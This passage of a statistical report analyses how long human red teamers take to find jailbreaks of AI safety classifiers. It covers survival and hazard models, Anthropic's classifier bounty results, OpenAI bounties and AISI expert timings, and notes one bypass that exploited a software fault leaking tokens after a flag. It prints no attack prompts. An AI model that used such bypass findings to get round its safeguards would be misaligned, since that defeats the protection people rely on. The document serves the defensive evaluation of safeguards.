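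A finite number of groups cannot produce a true heavy tail, because the slowest group eventually determines the tail. In the example of 100 attackers, once the specialists have succeeded, the survival function falls like e^(−t/2000), which is exponential. A power law requires rates that come arbitrarily close to zero.

This distinction has no practical effect in a short test. *Modeling and analysis of power-tail distributions via classical teletraffic methods* (2000) describes a method for approximating a power-law tail as closely as desired with a mixture of exponentials. A good fit needs only a few, and two are enough for a 40-hour test. The population with a = 1 and b = 93 has no finite mean. A population in which 15% of attackers have a mean of 27 hours and 85% have a mean of 159 has an overall mean of 139 hours. The two survival curves are never more than half a percentage point apart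 in the first 40 hours, but at 400 hours, 19% of the first population still have no bypass, compared with 7% of the second.

### Other reasons for a falling hazard

Differences in skill are only one possible cause of a falling group hazard. Identical attackers, each with a personal hazard that falls as a/(b + t), would produce the same distribution of times as the gamma mixture. As Vaupel and Yashin point out, any group's survival curve could come from a population of identical individuals. If each person contributes only one time, no statistical test can separate the two explanations.

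An individual's hazard might fall because people try their best ideas first and then run out. The easy flaws in a system may also be found first. If a developer fixes each flaw when someone reports it, or pays only for new ones, later attackers have to find something harder. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over the previous century. They explain that the biggest and most accessible fields tend to be found first, which could outweigh any growth in geologists' expertise. In red teaming, this selection would act on the flaws, and the hazard would fall over the calendar time of the whole programme, even for people who had just joined.

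The cause of the fall matters to an organiser deciding what to do next. If differences in skill explain it, as in the example of the two groups, another 40 hours from the people who have failed would yield 1.9 more bypasses on average, while recruiting 100 new people from the same population would yield 6.8. If people have run out of ideas, newcomers would help, but a hint or a new colleague might also help the existing team. If the easy flaws are gone, newcomers would do no better than the people they replaced.

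An organiser could also use these predictions to tell the causes apart. Giving each red teamer several comparable systems to attack would supply the repeated times that Proschan had. If the same people were fast on every system, the likely cause would be skill. If everyone started well on each new system and then slowed down, the likely cause would be that they ran out of ideas. To detect the loss of easy flaws, the organiser could stagger the starting dates and compare the first ten hours of early and late starters.

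Outside evidence about individuals can also help show whether hidden differences explain a falling group rate. Vaupel and Yashin discuss released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each person may become less likely to reoffend, but a mix of two groups, one reformed and the other incorrigible, would produce the same decline even if each person's risk were constant. They suggest suspecting hidden differences when what is known about individuals conflicts with the group pattern, as when individual reoffending rates appear to be roughly constant. They also say that more work is needed on how to tell when such differences are large enough to matter.

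### Learning

Learning pushes a person's hazard up, but selection can hide the improvement. Suppose each person's hazard grows in proportion to the hours worked, as zct, where c is the same for everyone and z is personal. If z has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance σ², the formulas of Vaupel and Yashin give a group hazard of

h(t) = ct / (1 + σ²ct²/2).

The group hazard rises until t = √(2/(cσ²)) and then falls. With c = 0.001 and σ² = 4, it peaks at about 22 hours, when it is 0.011 per hour, half the hazard of a person with z = 1. Every person is still getting better after that, but an organiser looking at the group curve might conclude that people start to tire.

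Vaupel and Yashin make a similar point with divorce rates, which rise in the early years of marriage and then fall. This pattern would also appear if some couples were immune to divorce and the risk for all the others rose steadily, even though it seems to suggest a seven-year itch. The equivalent for a safeguard is a cure model in which some attackers can never succeed and the rest keep learning.

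Faster learning can even produce a flat curve. If each person's hazard grows exponentially, as zce^(rt), the group hazard eventually levels off at r/σ². For example, if individual hazards double every ten hours and frailty has a variance of 4, the group hazard levels off at 0.017 per hour. A constant group hazard therefore doesn't prove that attackers are alike or that they have stopped learning. Vaupel and colleagues found that standard methods, which ignore frailty, underestimate how fast individuals age. For the same reason, individual attackers' learning will tend to look slower in group records from red teaming than it is.

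### Why a better safeguard can look worse later

Hidden differences between attackers also distort comparisons between safeguards. Suppose a new classifier halves every attacker's rate, and an organiser randomly assigns people to the old or new version. If the rates under the old version follow a gamma distribution, the group hazards are a/(b + t) for the old version and a/(2b + t) for the new one. The hazard ratio starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after b hours and 0.92 after 10b hours. The classifier seems to become less effective over time, although it still halves each person's rate.

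Randomisation doesn't prevent this, as Vaupel and Yashin stress for medical trials. The two groups are comparable at the start, but the best attackers get past the weaker safeguard sooner, so the attackers still trying in the two groups are no longer comparable.

The group hazards of two versions can even switch order during a test. Suppose a new version raises the five specialists' mean time from 10 hours to 40 and changes nothing for the 95 others. The group hazard starts out about two-thirds lower under the new version. The hazard curves cross after about 19 hours, and by 40 hours the new version's hazard is about 60% higher because more of its specialists are still working. The new version is still better, with 5.0 expected bypasses in 40 hours compared with 6.8, but an analyst who compared only the second half of the test would pick the wrong one. Comparing survival curves or restricted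 means from the start of the test avoids that mistake.

### The first bypass among many attackers

Reports about a new system often give the time until someone first broke it. This is the shortest of the attackers' times, and it depends heavily on how many people tried.

If n attackers start together and work independently, the probability that none has succeeded by time t is S(t)^n. If they all have the same constant hazard, with a mean of θ hours each, this probability is e^(−nt/θ) and the mean time to the first bypass is θ/n, so a hundred attackers would on average need a hundredth of the time that one would. With the gamma mixture, the probability is (1 + t/b)^(−na), and the mean time to the first bypass is b/(na − 1) if na > 1. This mean can be finite even when the mean time for a single attacker is infinite, which happens when a ≤ 1.

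The table uses two of the earlier populations: equal attackers with a mean of 112 hours, and unequal attackers with a = 1 and b = 93.

| Number of attackers | Equal: first bypass | Equal: person-hours | Unequal: first bypass | Unequal: person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 hours | 112 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 56 hours | 112 | 93 hours | 187 |
| 5 | 22 hours | 112 | 23 hours | 117 |
| 20 | 5.6 hours | 112 | 4.9 hours | 98 |
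| 100 | 1.1 hours | 112 | 0.9 hours | 94 |

When attackers differ in speed, the total work before the first bypass falls as the team grows, because a larger team is more likely to include someone fast. If all attackers are equal, team size makes no difference to the total. For teams of five or more, the two populations give very similar results, even though the mean is 112 hours in one and infinite in the other. The time of the first bypass in a large programme therefore provides almost no information about the tail.

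A small team's result depends on whether it happens to include a specialist. If 5% of a large pool are specialists like those in the earlier example, a team of ten chosen at random has a 60% chance of including none. Such a team would need 200 hours on average to get its first bypass, while a team with one specialist would need fewer than ten hours. Two organisers could therefore test the same safeguard in the same way and report times that differ twentyfold.

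These formulas assume that attackers work independently. If everyone begins with the same public technique, the minimum time falls more slowly than θ/n as attackers are added. Sharing useful findings would make it fall faster.

### Unlucky starts and restarts

Heavy tails can appear even when the searcher and the task are both fixed. The clearest evidence comes from computer programs that solve constraint problems, such as building a school timetable. These programs make one choice at a time and backtrack when they reach a dead end. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) made some of the choices random and ran the same program thousands of times on the same problem.

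On one puzzle, which involved completing a partly filled grid, half of the 10,000 runs finished after at most one backtrack. Yet 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000. On a timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were still going after a million. For the grid puzzle, the average over runs never settled down as the number of runs increased, while the median quickly settled at 1. In all eight cases for which they estimated the exponent of the tail, which corresponds to a in the gamma mixture, it was between 0.10 and 0.67, low enough for an infinite mean. (They reserve the term "heavy tail" for power laws with an exponent below 2, so by their definition a log-normal distribution doesn't have one.)

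They explain this by suggesting that a few critical choices determine most of the solution. A run finishes quickly if these choices are good, but a bad early choice can leave it searching for a very long time through combinations that could never work. They present this account as intuitive, not proven, and some kinds of search showed no heavy tail. Still, it shows that differences in frailty need not be differences in skill. A red teamer who commits early to a hopeless approach could take a very long time to find a bypass, even if the same person might have succeeded in an hour from a different start.

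If bad luck at the start causes the tail, starting again removes it. Suppose the program gives up after c backtracks and begins afresh with new random choices. If B is the length of an uninterrupted run, the probability that the total exceeds s is at most

P(B > c)^⌊s/c⌋,

where ⌊s/c⌋ is the number of complete attempts that fit into s. This bound falls exponentially, whatever the distribution of B, as long as an attempt has some chance of finishing within c. In one test with a budget of 300 backtracks, Gomes and colleagues cut the failure rate from about 70% to 0.01% by restarting after every four.

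The cutoff has to suit the problem. For a hard logistics problem, the mean number of backtracks was 1,861 with a cutoff of 16. It rose to 147,816 with a cutoff of 4, because hardly any attempt had time to succeed, and to 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000, because long runs again accounted for most of the backtracks.

According to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020), this explanation doesn't carry over to modern solvers, which learn from the dead ends they meet. Restarts help these solvers even when nothing in them is random, so a benefit from restarting doesn't prove that there was a heavy tail.

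Starting over might help a human attacker a lot if they are stuck on a bad approach, but it doesn't help if they have a fixed, low rate of success. A person also can't forget the first attempt as a program can, and may drift back to the same idea. Replacing the person changes both the skill and the approach.

If an organiser replaces every attacker who fails for c hours with a new one from the same population, the expected total work before a bypass is the restricted mean at c divided by the probability of success within c. For the unequal attackers in the last table and a limit of 40 hours, this is 33.3/0.3, or 111 hours, whereas the mean without replacement is infinite. For the five specialists and 95 others, it is 38.1/0.068, or 561 hours. The pooled estimate is the expected work per bypass for someone who can keep hiring new people for up to 40 hours each, although it was wrong as a mean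 time to bypass for any individual attacker. It may describe a well-funded organisation fairly well but a lone attacker poorly, which matters for the risk estimates discussed later.

### Testing for a power law

A straight line on a plot of the survival function with logarithmic scales on both axes is weak evidence of a power law. People often look for one because a power law produces it, but other distributions can look similar. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on such a plot. Fitting a line by least squares can also give a badly wrong exponent. In one of their tests on 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5, a common version of the method gave 1.39, with an error estimate too small to reveal the problem.

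They recommend three steps instead. First, the analyst finds the point above which the data lie closest to a fitted power law, takes that as the start of the tail, and estimates the tail's exponent by maximum likelihood. Second, the analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and counts how often they deviate from their own best fits by more than the real data do. If this happens 10% of the time or less, the analyst rules out the power law. Third, the analyst compares the power law's likelihood with that of alternatives such as the log-normal, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

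The third step is needed because passing the second proves little when the sample is small. With 100 values or fewer, their test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential or a log-normal. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 50 values for estimating the exponent and about 1,000 values in the tail for locating where the tail starts. In the two-group example, an organiser would need over 700 attackers to get 50 bypasses in a 40-hour test, and nearly 15,000 to get 1,000 bypasses.

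Their formula for the exponent also uses completed times only, and most red-team times are censored. The likelihood for censored data gives a simple replacement. If the tail begins at m hours and d people succeed after that point, the estimate of a is

d / Σ ln(tᵢ/m),

where the sum includes everyone who worked for longer than m, whether or not they succeeded. It is the earlier rule turned upside down, bypasses divided by exposure, with exposure measured on a logarithmic scale. Gomes and colleagues derived an estimator of this kind because they had stopped their longest runs, usually at a million backtracks.

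For the ten red teamers in the first section's table, the formula gives a tail exponent of 0.15 if the tail begins at 3 hours, 0.22 if it begins at 10 and 0.56 if it begins at 20. The constant-hazard model, with a mean of 56 hours, fits the same data equally well, even though a true tail exponent below 1 would imply an infinite mean. On logarithmic axes, the slope of any survival curve at time t is −t·h(t), where h(t) is the hazard. With a constant hazard of 1/56 per hour, the size of the slope is t/56, which stays below 1 until 56 hours and rises with t, much as the three estimates rise with the tail's starting time. An estimated exponent below 1 is therefore weak evidence of an infinite mean when the test is shorter than the mean time to bypass.

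Even showing that the hazard falls is hard. A typical record from the 100 attackers would contain seven bypasses, four of them in the first ten hours. If the hazard were constant, four or more of the seven would fall in the first ten hours about 8% of the time. A test at the usual 5% significance level would therefore often fail to detect a ninefold fall in the hazard.

Lengthening the attempts helps much more than adding people. A 40-hour test would need tens of thousands of attackers to distinguish the power law with a = 1 from the two-group model that imitates it. With a 400-hour limit, fewer than a hundred would probably be enough. They would work about 13,000 hours in total, nearly three times what Sharma and colleagues estimated for their entire bounty programme.

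## Bounty programmes: hours worked and discoveries made

The most detailed public figures on human effort against AI safeguards come from Anthropic. Between January 2025 and January 2026, it published results from three rounds of tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Red teamers worked for thousands of hours and found very few universal jailbreaks. But Anthropic published totals rather than data for each person, which limits what others can infer about how long a bypass takes.

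### The first programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 red teamers, mostly from a pool of 800 applicants, and 183 became active. A language model scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and most of those invited had attacked AI systems before. Over two months, participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nobody got all ten answered. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

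The mean estimate of the red teamers' total work is 4,720 hours. With no successes and a constant hazard, this gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 1,600 hours on the mean time to bypass. If the true total was 3,242 hours, the low end of its 90% interval, the limit drops to about 1,100 hours.

The safeguard in this test was unusually strict and impractical to deploy, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A time to bypass is of little use without the refusal rate, since a system that refused everything would never be broken.

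One report seemed at first to answer every question. It depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. Counting it would raise the number of successes from zero to one and change the estimate to 4,720 hours per success, with a 95% interval from about 850 to 186,000.

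The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports got past the safeguard on the easiest question at half the detail of an unprotected model, but only four did so on the hardest. Because a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, the hardest ones largely determined how long it would take to find one. Nine reports answered more than six questions at half detail, or one per 524 hours. Even these may overstate the danger, because Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers matched the grading rubric without giving much usable help.

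The payment rules affect the result in the other direction. The programme paid red teamers once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it further. Payment was in effect a stopping point, which makes the programme weaker evidence of how long it would take to get an answer about as detailed as the unprotected model's.

### Turning query logs into hours

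Sharma and colleagues inferred the hours by counting the intervals that contained a query, so their estimate depends on the interval length. Suppose someone works from 9:00 to 10:00 and sends queries at 9:00, 9:04, 9:13, 9:31 and 9:33. With five-minute intervals, three contain a query, so the estimate is 15 minutes. With 15-minute intervals it is 30 minutes, and with half-hour intervals it is the full hour. The estimate leaves out time people spend thinking if the intervals are short, and counts breaks as work if they are long.

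The researchers set the interval length using their survey of 69 participants, and paid $50 for each response regardless of the hours reported. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the 69 people, allowing repeats, and redoing the calculation each time. To check whether the resulting intervals were wide enough, they ran 1,000 trials, each time setting the interval length using 45 of the people and predicting the total hours of the other 24.

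The ordinary bootstrap produced intervals that were too narrow in this check. Its 99.9% interval, which runs from roughly the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, contained the reported total in only 90% of trials. The published interval corrects for this, but not for people overstating their hours in the survey. Automated queries seem to have been a smaller problem, since excluding those sent much faster than a person could manage changed the mean estimate by less than 150 hours.

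An uncertainty of a little over a factor of two in the hours worked is tolerable, because when a test produces one success, the 95% interval for the hours per success spans a factor of 220 even if the hours are known exactly. More accurate timing would improve the pooled estimate only slightly.

The lack of data on how long each person worked is a bigger problem. The same 4,720 hours could come from 183 people who each worked about 26 hours, or from ten people who worked 300 hours each and 173 who worked about ten. In the first case, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of similar people would succeed within 26 hours, but we would know nothing about longer attempts. In the second, ten people would have failed for 300 hours, and we could say with the same confidence that fewer than 26% of people like them would succeed in that time. The second kind of evidence is much more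 useful for studying persistent attackers, but we can't tell from the published total which kind we have.

Sharma and colleagues calculated each user's time before adding them up, so they could presumably have published 183 anonymous rows with hours and results. Each person's hours would be rough, though their query count would be exact. The survey was used to calibrate only the total hours, and one interval length can't suit both a person who thinks for half an hour between queries and one who runs a script. Other researchers could use either hours or query counts to draw a Kaplan-Meier curve for partial successes, such as the first answer to more than six questions.

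### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's own account of the results (2025), nobody passed all eight in the first five days, and four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was on the borderline. The other two had answered all the questions with methods that didn't meet its definition. (The "participant" with the universal jailbreak was a team of two.)

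Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats, but according to a footnote, this counts only people who passed at least one level. In total, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, had over 800,000 chats and spent more than 10,000 hours.

| Who counts | People | Hours | Hours per participant who passed all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at least one level | 339 | about 3,700 | about 925 |
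| Everyone | 13,960 | over 10,000 | over 2,500 |

Anthropic used the filter to see how well the system resisted people with jailbreaking experience. Most of the people the filter excluded were probably just curious, since they averaged about half an hour each. But passing a level is itself a partial success, so the filter also excluded anyone who worked hard without passing one, and their unfinished attempts should count in the system's favour. A minimum number of queries, like the one in the first programme, would have excluded casual visitors without depending so directly on success.

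The totals don't measure how long the winners needed. The demonstration lasted seven days, so no individual can have worked more than 168 hours on it, and the results don't include how long any of the four spent. It is also unclear whether the 3,700 hours run to the first success or to the end of the week. The Decoder (2025) quotes Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, who announced on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Anthropic's final figures are almost the same. If both sets of figures cover the same people, hardly anyone worked after the first success, which seems unlikely because other participants finished around the same time. The earlier figures may have included everyone and the final ones only the 339.

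All four successes came on the last two days, which suggests that the rate of success rose during the week. If successes were equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. That slightly overstates the evidence, because nobody picked out those two days in advance. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have led to more effort later in the week. Participants may also have learned from each other.

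Even without any of this, the eight levels would make the hazard rise over time. If each level takes an attacker 10 hours on average, with a constant hazard, all eight take an average of 80 hours, and the chance of finishing within 20 hours is about 0.1%. For a single step with a constant hazard and the same mean of 80 hours, the chance would be 22%. A long quiet period at the start of a multi-level challenge is therefore normal, and is weak evidence of what will happen next. For the same reason, dividing exposure by successes underestimates a system's safety in the first hours and overestimates its safety later, at least until differences between attackers start to lower the group hazard.

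Two features of the demonstration probably made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a criminal could find that out only by trying to use the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Leaving the classifiers unchanged makes the data easier to interpret, because participants spent all their hours attacking the same system.

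A universal jailbreak was found in the public test and none in the first, but these numbers are too small to show that the public version was weaker. If the two versions were equally hard to break per hour, a single universal jailbreak would fall in the public test 44% of the time, based on 4,720 hours of work in the first test and 3,700 in the public one.

### Findings per query in four systems

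The third round allows the best comparison. Cunningham and colleagues report tests of four systems, each with eight questions. The oldest has one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the model's answer. The second uses an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third saves money by using a small classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth, which Anthropic describes as production-grade, replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

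Their main measure is the number of high-risk findings per query. A high-risk finding is an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. They warn that their other measures depend much more on the amount of testing, which differed between systems. The intervals in the table are this report's own calculations from their counts and assume that findings are independent events with a constant rate.

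| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The rates fall in the order one would hope for, but the intervals overlap heavily. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the first two systems' combined queries. If the two were equally strong, each of their 15 findings would have a 24.5% chance of being on the exchange classifier, and the probability of two or fewer being on it would be 0.25. The older system's true rate could be anything from half to about 19 times that of the exchange classifier. The same calculation for the oldest system against the production-grade one gives a probability of 0.15.

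The near-identical rates that Cunningham and colleagues note for the exchange and two-stage systems don't show much either. With only two findings for one system and five for the other, the two-stage system's true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the exchange classifier's to ten times as high.

There is better evidence that the newer design helps in general. All three newer systems read prompts and answers together, and testers found eight bypasses in 993,000 queries to them, less than half the rate for the oldest system. If the rate had not changed, a result that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the systems were grouped after the results were seen. Reliably detecting a halving of the hazard requires about 88 bypasses, and all four tests together produced 21.

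Universal jailbreaks are even rarer. Red teamers found four on the oldest system, one on the exchange classifier and none on the other two. If the production-grade system were exactly as weak as the oldest one, there would still be a 37% chance that all four jailbreaks found across the two systems were on the oldest, because the production-grade system received fewer queries. The same comparison for the two-stage system gives a 9% chance.

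These calculations probably understate the uncertainty because they treat findings as independent, although one skilled person can submit several. If three people made most of the 13 findings, we would learn much less about attackers in general than if 13 different people had made one each.

### What a query measures

The rate per query uses an exact count, and it corrects, at least roughly, for the oldest system having received three and a half times as many queries as the newest. A plain count of findings would make the newest system look better than it should.

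The rate of findings per query doesn't account for how people use their queries. In the production-grade test, testers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. The 339 people in the public demonstration averaged about 80 chats an hour. A red teamer who scripts small variations of an attack can send hundreds of queries for each new idea, while another might spend an hour writing a single query. If testers start sending twice as many queries for the same amount of thought, the rate halves even though the safeguard hasn't improved.

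Changes to Anthropic's rules could have had this effect. Red teamers used credits to send queries to the oldest and exchange systems, but queries to the two-stage and production-grade systems needed no credits, which may have encouraged people to send more. The organisers also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and handed out old questions with their grading rubrics for practice. The higher maximum and the practice material should lead to more findings, but the lower rewards for partial success might lead people to withhold a six-question attack or not finish it.

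They also replaced four of the eight questions. In the first programme, more than seven times as many reports succeeded on the easiest question as on the hardest, so replacing half the questions could easily change the rate of findings by as much as the classifiers did. The underlying model also differed between tests, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

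Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who joined the programme to use the model for something else. This is sensible and probably has little effect on the rate, but it could exclude the queries of a very careful attacker who triggered few refusals.

Even a perfect count of queries would not account for differences between attackers, because the rate adjusts for the amount of testing but not for how many people did it.

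Results can depend heavily on who takes part. In the bounty programme, 569,000 queries to the two-stage system produced no universal jailbreaks, but experts outside the programme found some. Cunningham and colleagues report neither the experts' hours nor their number of queries, so the table cannot include them. The rate for this system describes the people the bounty attracted and should not be used for a well-equipped expert team. There is no strong reason to treat the clean record of the production-grade system differently.

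### The hours reported by finders

Participants who submitted an attack also stated how long it took to develop. The published times refer to different kinds of success.

| System | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 27 hours on average | four universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | 100 hours | one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage | 33 hours on average | high-risk findings |
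| Production-grade | 30 hours | one high-risk finding |

The exchange classifier looks strongest when the systems are ranked by discovery time, and the production-grade system is barely better than the oldest one. But the production-grade system ranks first by findings per query. The rankings conflict mainly because the discovery times leave out everyone who failed.

A safeguard can become much stronger while the average time among people who get past it barely changes. Suppose everyone works for up to 60 hours and has the same constant hazard. If the mean time to bypass is 100 hours, those who succeed take 27.0 hours on average. If the mean is 500 hours, they take 29.4, and if it is 5,000 hours, 50 times the first figure, they take 29.9. When successes are rare, they are spread almost evenly over the time people are willing to work, so their average is close to half that time. Anthropic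 set no 60-hour limit, but if most people gave up after a week or two of full-time work, that might explain why the reported averages are near 30 hours for very different systems.

If the oldest system's red teamers also sent 114 queries an hour, their 695,000 queries would have taken about 6,100 hours. That is roughly 1,500 hours for each of the four universal jailbreaks, whereas the finders reported 27 hours. The 1,500-hour estimate is crude because people who pay for queries may send them more slowly, but a slower pace would make the gap larger.

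The production-grade test is the only one of the four with a published estimate of total hours. It produced one high-risk finding in 1,736 hours, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 310 to 69,000 hours per finding. It produced no universal jailbreaks, so the mean time to find one is above about 580 hours with 95% confidence. Both figures assume a constant hazard, and neither is strictly comparable with the 30 hours reported by the person who made the high-risk finding. The total comes from logs with five-minute intervals, which miss longer stretches of thinking, while the 30 hours is a personal estimate that may include them.

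Cunningham and colleagues also compare the shortest discovery time for each system, and note that the production-grade system's, at 30 hours, is the longest. That system had only one finding, so 30 hours is also its average and its longest time. If finders' times were spread evenly between 0 and 60 hours, the shortest of 13 would average about 4 hours, the shortest of five 10 hours, the shortest of two 20 hours, and a single time 30 hours. A system with fewer findings will therefore tend to have a higher minimum even if each finding takes just as long. Fewer findings may well reflect a better safeguard, but the rate per query already accounts for that, and less testing also tends to raise the minimum.

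The exchange classifier had two high-risk findings, one of which took 100 hours. The other must have taken less than 30, because 30 hours is the highest minimum of the four systems. The 100-hour figure is correct for the universal jailbreak, but it is more than three times the time needed to find a serious weakness.

Participants estimate their hours after the fact, and reported times such as 30 and 100 hours look rounded. It is also unclear whether they should count time spent on failed ideas from the first week, or on techniques developed earlier against another model. For the later tests, Anthropic required participants to document how they developed an attack, which should help, though comparing each finder's estimate with the query logs would help more.

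### Other developers

OpenAI runs similar programmes but has published far less about their results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that answered five biology questions, and placed all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the bounty would become a continuing private programme with double the reward. Neither announcement reports how many people took part, how many hours they worked or how many attacks succeeded. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 system card that it wants to learn whether a universal jailbreak exists after release so that it can fix it quickly, which a programme can do well without producing usable data on time to bypass.

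Paying only the first person to succeed would also make such data harder to interpret. Once someone wins, the others have little reason to continue, so their attempts end because of another person's success. The organiser learns only the shortest success time, which depends heavily on how many people took part. Anthropic's public demonstration had this rule at first, although the company later paid the other two people who had passed all the levels.

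For other tests, OpenAI has given a measure of effort but not the results needed to use it. SC Media reports that a spokesperson put the internal and external red teaming of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 5,000 hours, but that total can't be turned into a rate without a count of bypasses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of testing by four private organisations, but that is calendar time, which could represent a few hundred hours of work or several thousand. OpenAI also improved the safeguards during the testing as weaknesses were reported, so the effort was spread over several versions, and hours spent on an early version are weak evidence of how long the final one would last.

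Outside formal programmes, even the number of successes is open to dispute, because researchers and developers can disagree about what counts as a bypass. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. As Kovacs reports in *SecurityWeek*, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

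## Timed tests by small expert teams

Bounty programmes attract hundreds of people but produce very few universal jailbreaks, whereas small expert teams usually get past the safeguards they attack. The best-known figures come from AISI, whose red team has worked with most of the leading AI companies and measures how strong their safeguards are by how long its own attacks take.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* defines the measure as the time and effort an expert red teamer takes to find a universal attack that gets a high rate of compliance. AISI bases its claim of a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort on the comparison described earlier, between 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies says his team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only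 10 minutes for other harms on the same model. He also says that, among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

### What one time per model can show

Each comparison rests on one time per model, or per type of request. To see how much chance could contribute, suppose that an expert's time to bypass has a constant hazard, with mean μ₁ for the earlier model and μ₂ for the later one. If T₁ and T₂ are the observed times, then 2T₁/μ₁ and 2T₂/μ₂ each follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Their ratio,

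(T₂/μ₂) / (T₁/μ₁),

therefore follows the F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. This has a very simple form, P(F ≤ x) = x/(1 + x), so 2.5% of it lies below 1/39 and 2.5% above 39. The 95% interval for μ₂/μ₁ runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39.

| Comparison | Times | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes and 7 hours | 42 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
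| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes and 5 hours | 30 | 0.8 to 1,200 |
| Models from two companies | 30 minutes and 5 hours | 10 | 0.3 to 390 |

Only the 42-fold ratio rules out equal difficulty, and it does so narrowly. If the two models were equally hard, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur 2/43 of the time, or 4.7%.

The calculation assumes that the attackers were equally skilled. If the same person attacked both models, skill cancels out of the ratio because it multiplies the hazard on both. If AISI had drawn a different attacker for each model from a population as varied as the gamma mixture with a = 1, the interval would widen to between 0.25 and 7,000. AISI's experts presumably vary much less, which is a good reason to have one small team do all the tests.

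An expert's times could also vary less than a constant hazard implies. If a universal jailbreak takes four steps in a row, each with the same constant hazard, the ratio follows an F distribution with 8 and 8 degrees of freedom, and the interval narrows to between 9.5 and 190. Even with a constant hazard for the whole jailbreak, testing three experts per model would narrow the interval to about 7 to 240, if the ratio between average times were still 42.

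None of these intervals accounts for how AISI chose which models to compare. AISI acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and types of misuse measured. If a team tested five models that were equally hard to break, the longest time would be at least 42 times the shortest about 22% of the time. However, AISI plausibly attributes the difference to layers of safeguards that several companies had added in the meantime, particularly against biological misuse.

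### When the clock starts

The 10-minute result involved almost no searching, because the expert used a public attack. Repeating the test would probably take about 10 minutes again, so treating that time as a random draw exaggerates the role of luck. If we hold the 10 minutes fixed and let only the seven hours vary, the interval for the ratio becomes 11 to 1,700.

That interval still compares two different activities, applying a known attack and inventing a new one. The later model required a new attack, which is good evidence that its safeguard was better, regardless of the exact number of hours.

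Adding the missing discovery time wouldn't produce a single correct figure either. Suppose someone spent 50 hours discovering the public attack, which then broke 20 models in 10 minutes each. Dividing the total effort equally gives 2 hours 40 minutes per model. If we counted all 50 hours toward the model AISI tested, it would look seven times as strong as the later one, although anyone who had read about the attack could break it in minutes.

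The same will happen to the seven-hour attack if someone publishes it. The next attacker might then need only a few minutes, until the developer blocks the attack. Seven hours is therefore an estimate of how long the first successful attacker needs. Later attackers' times depend heavily on whether the attack stays secret and how fast the developer responds.

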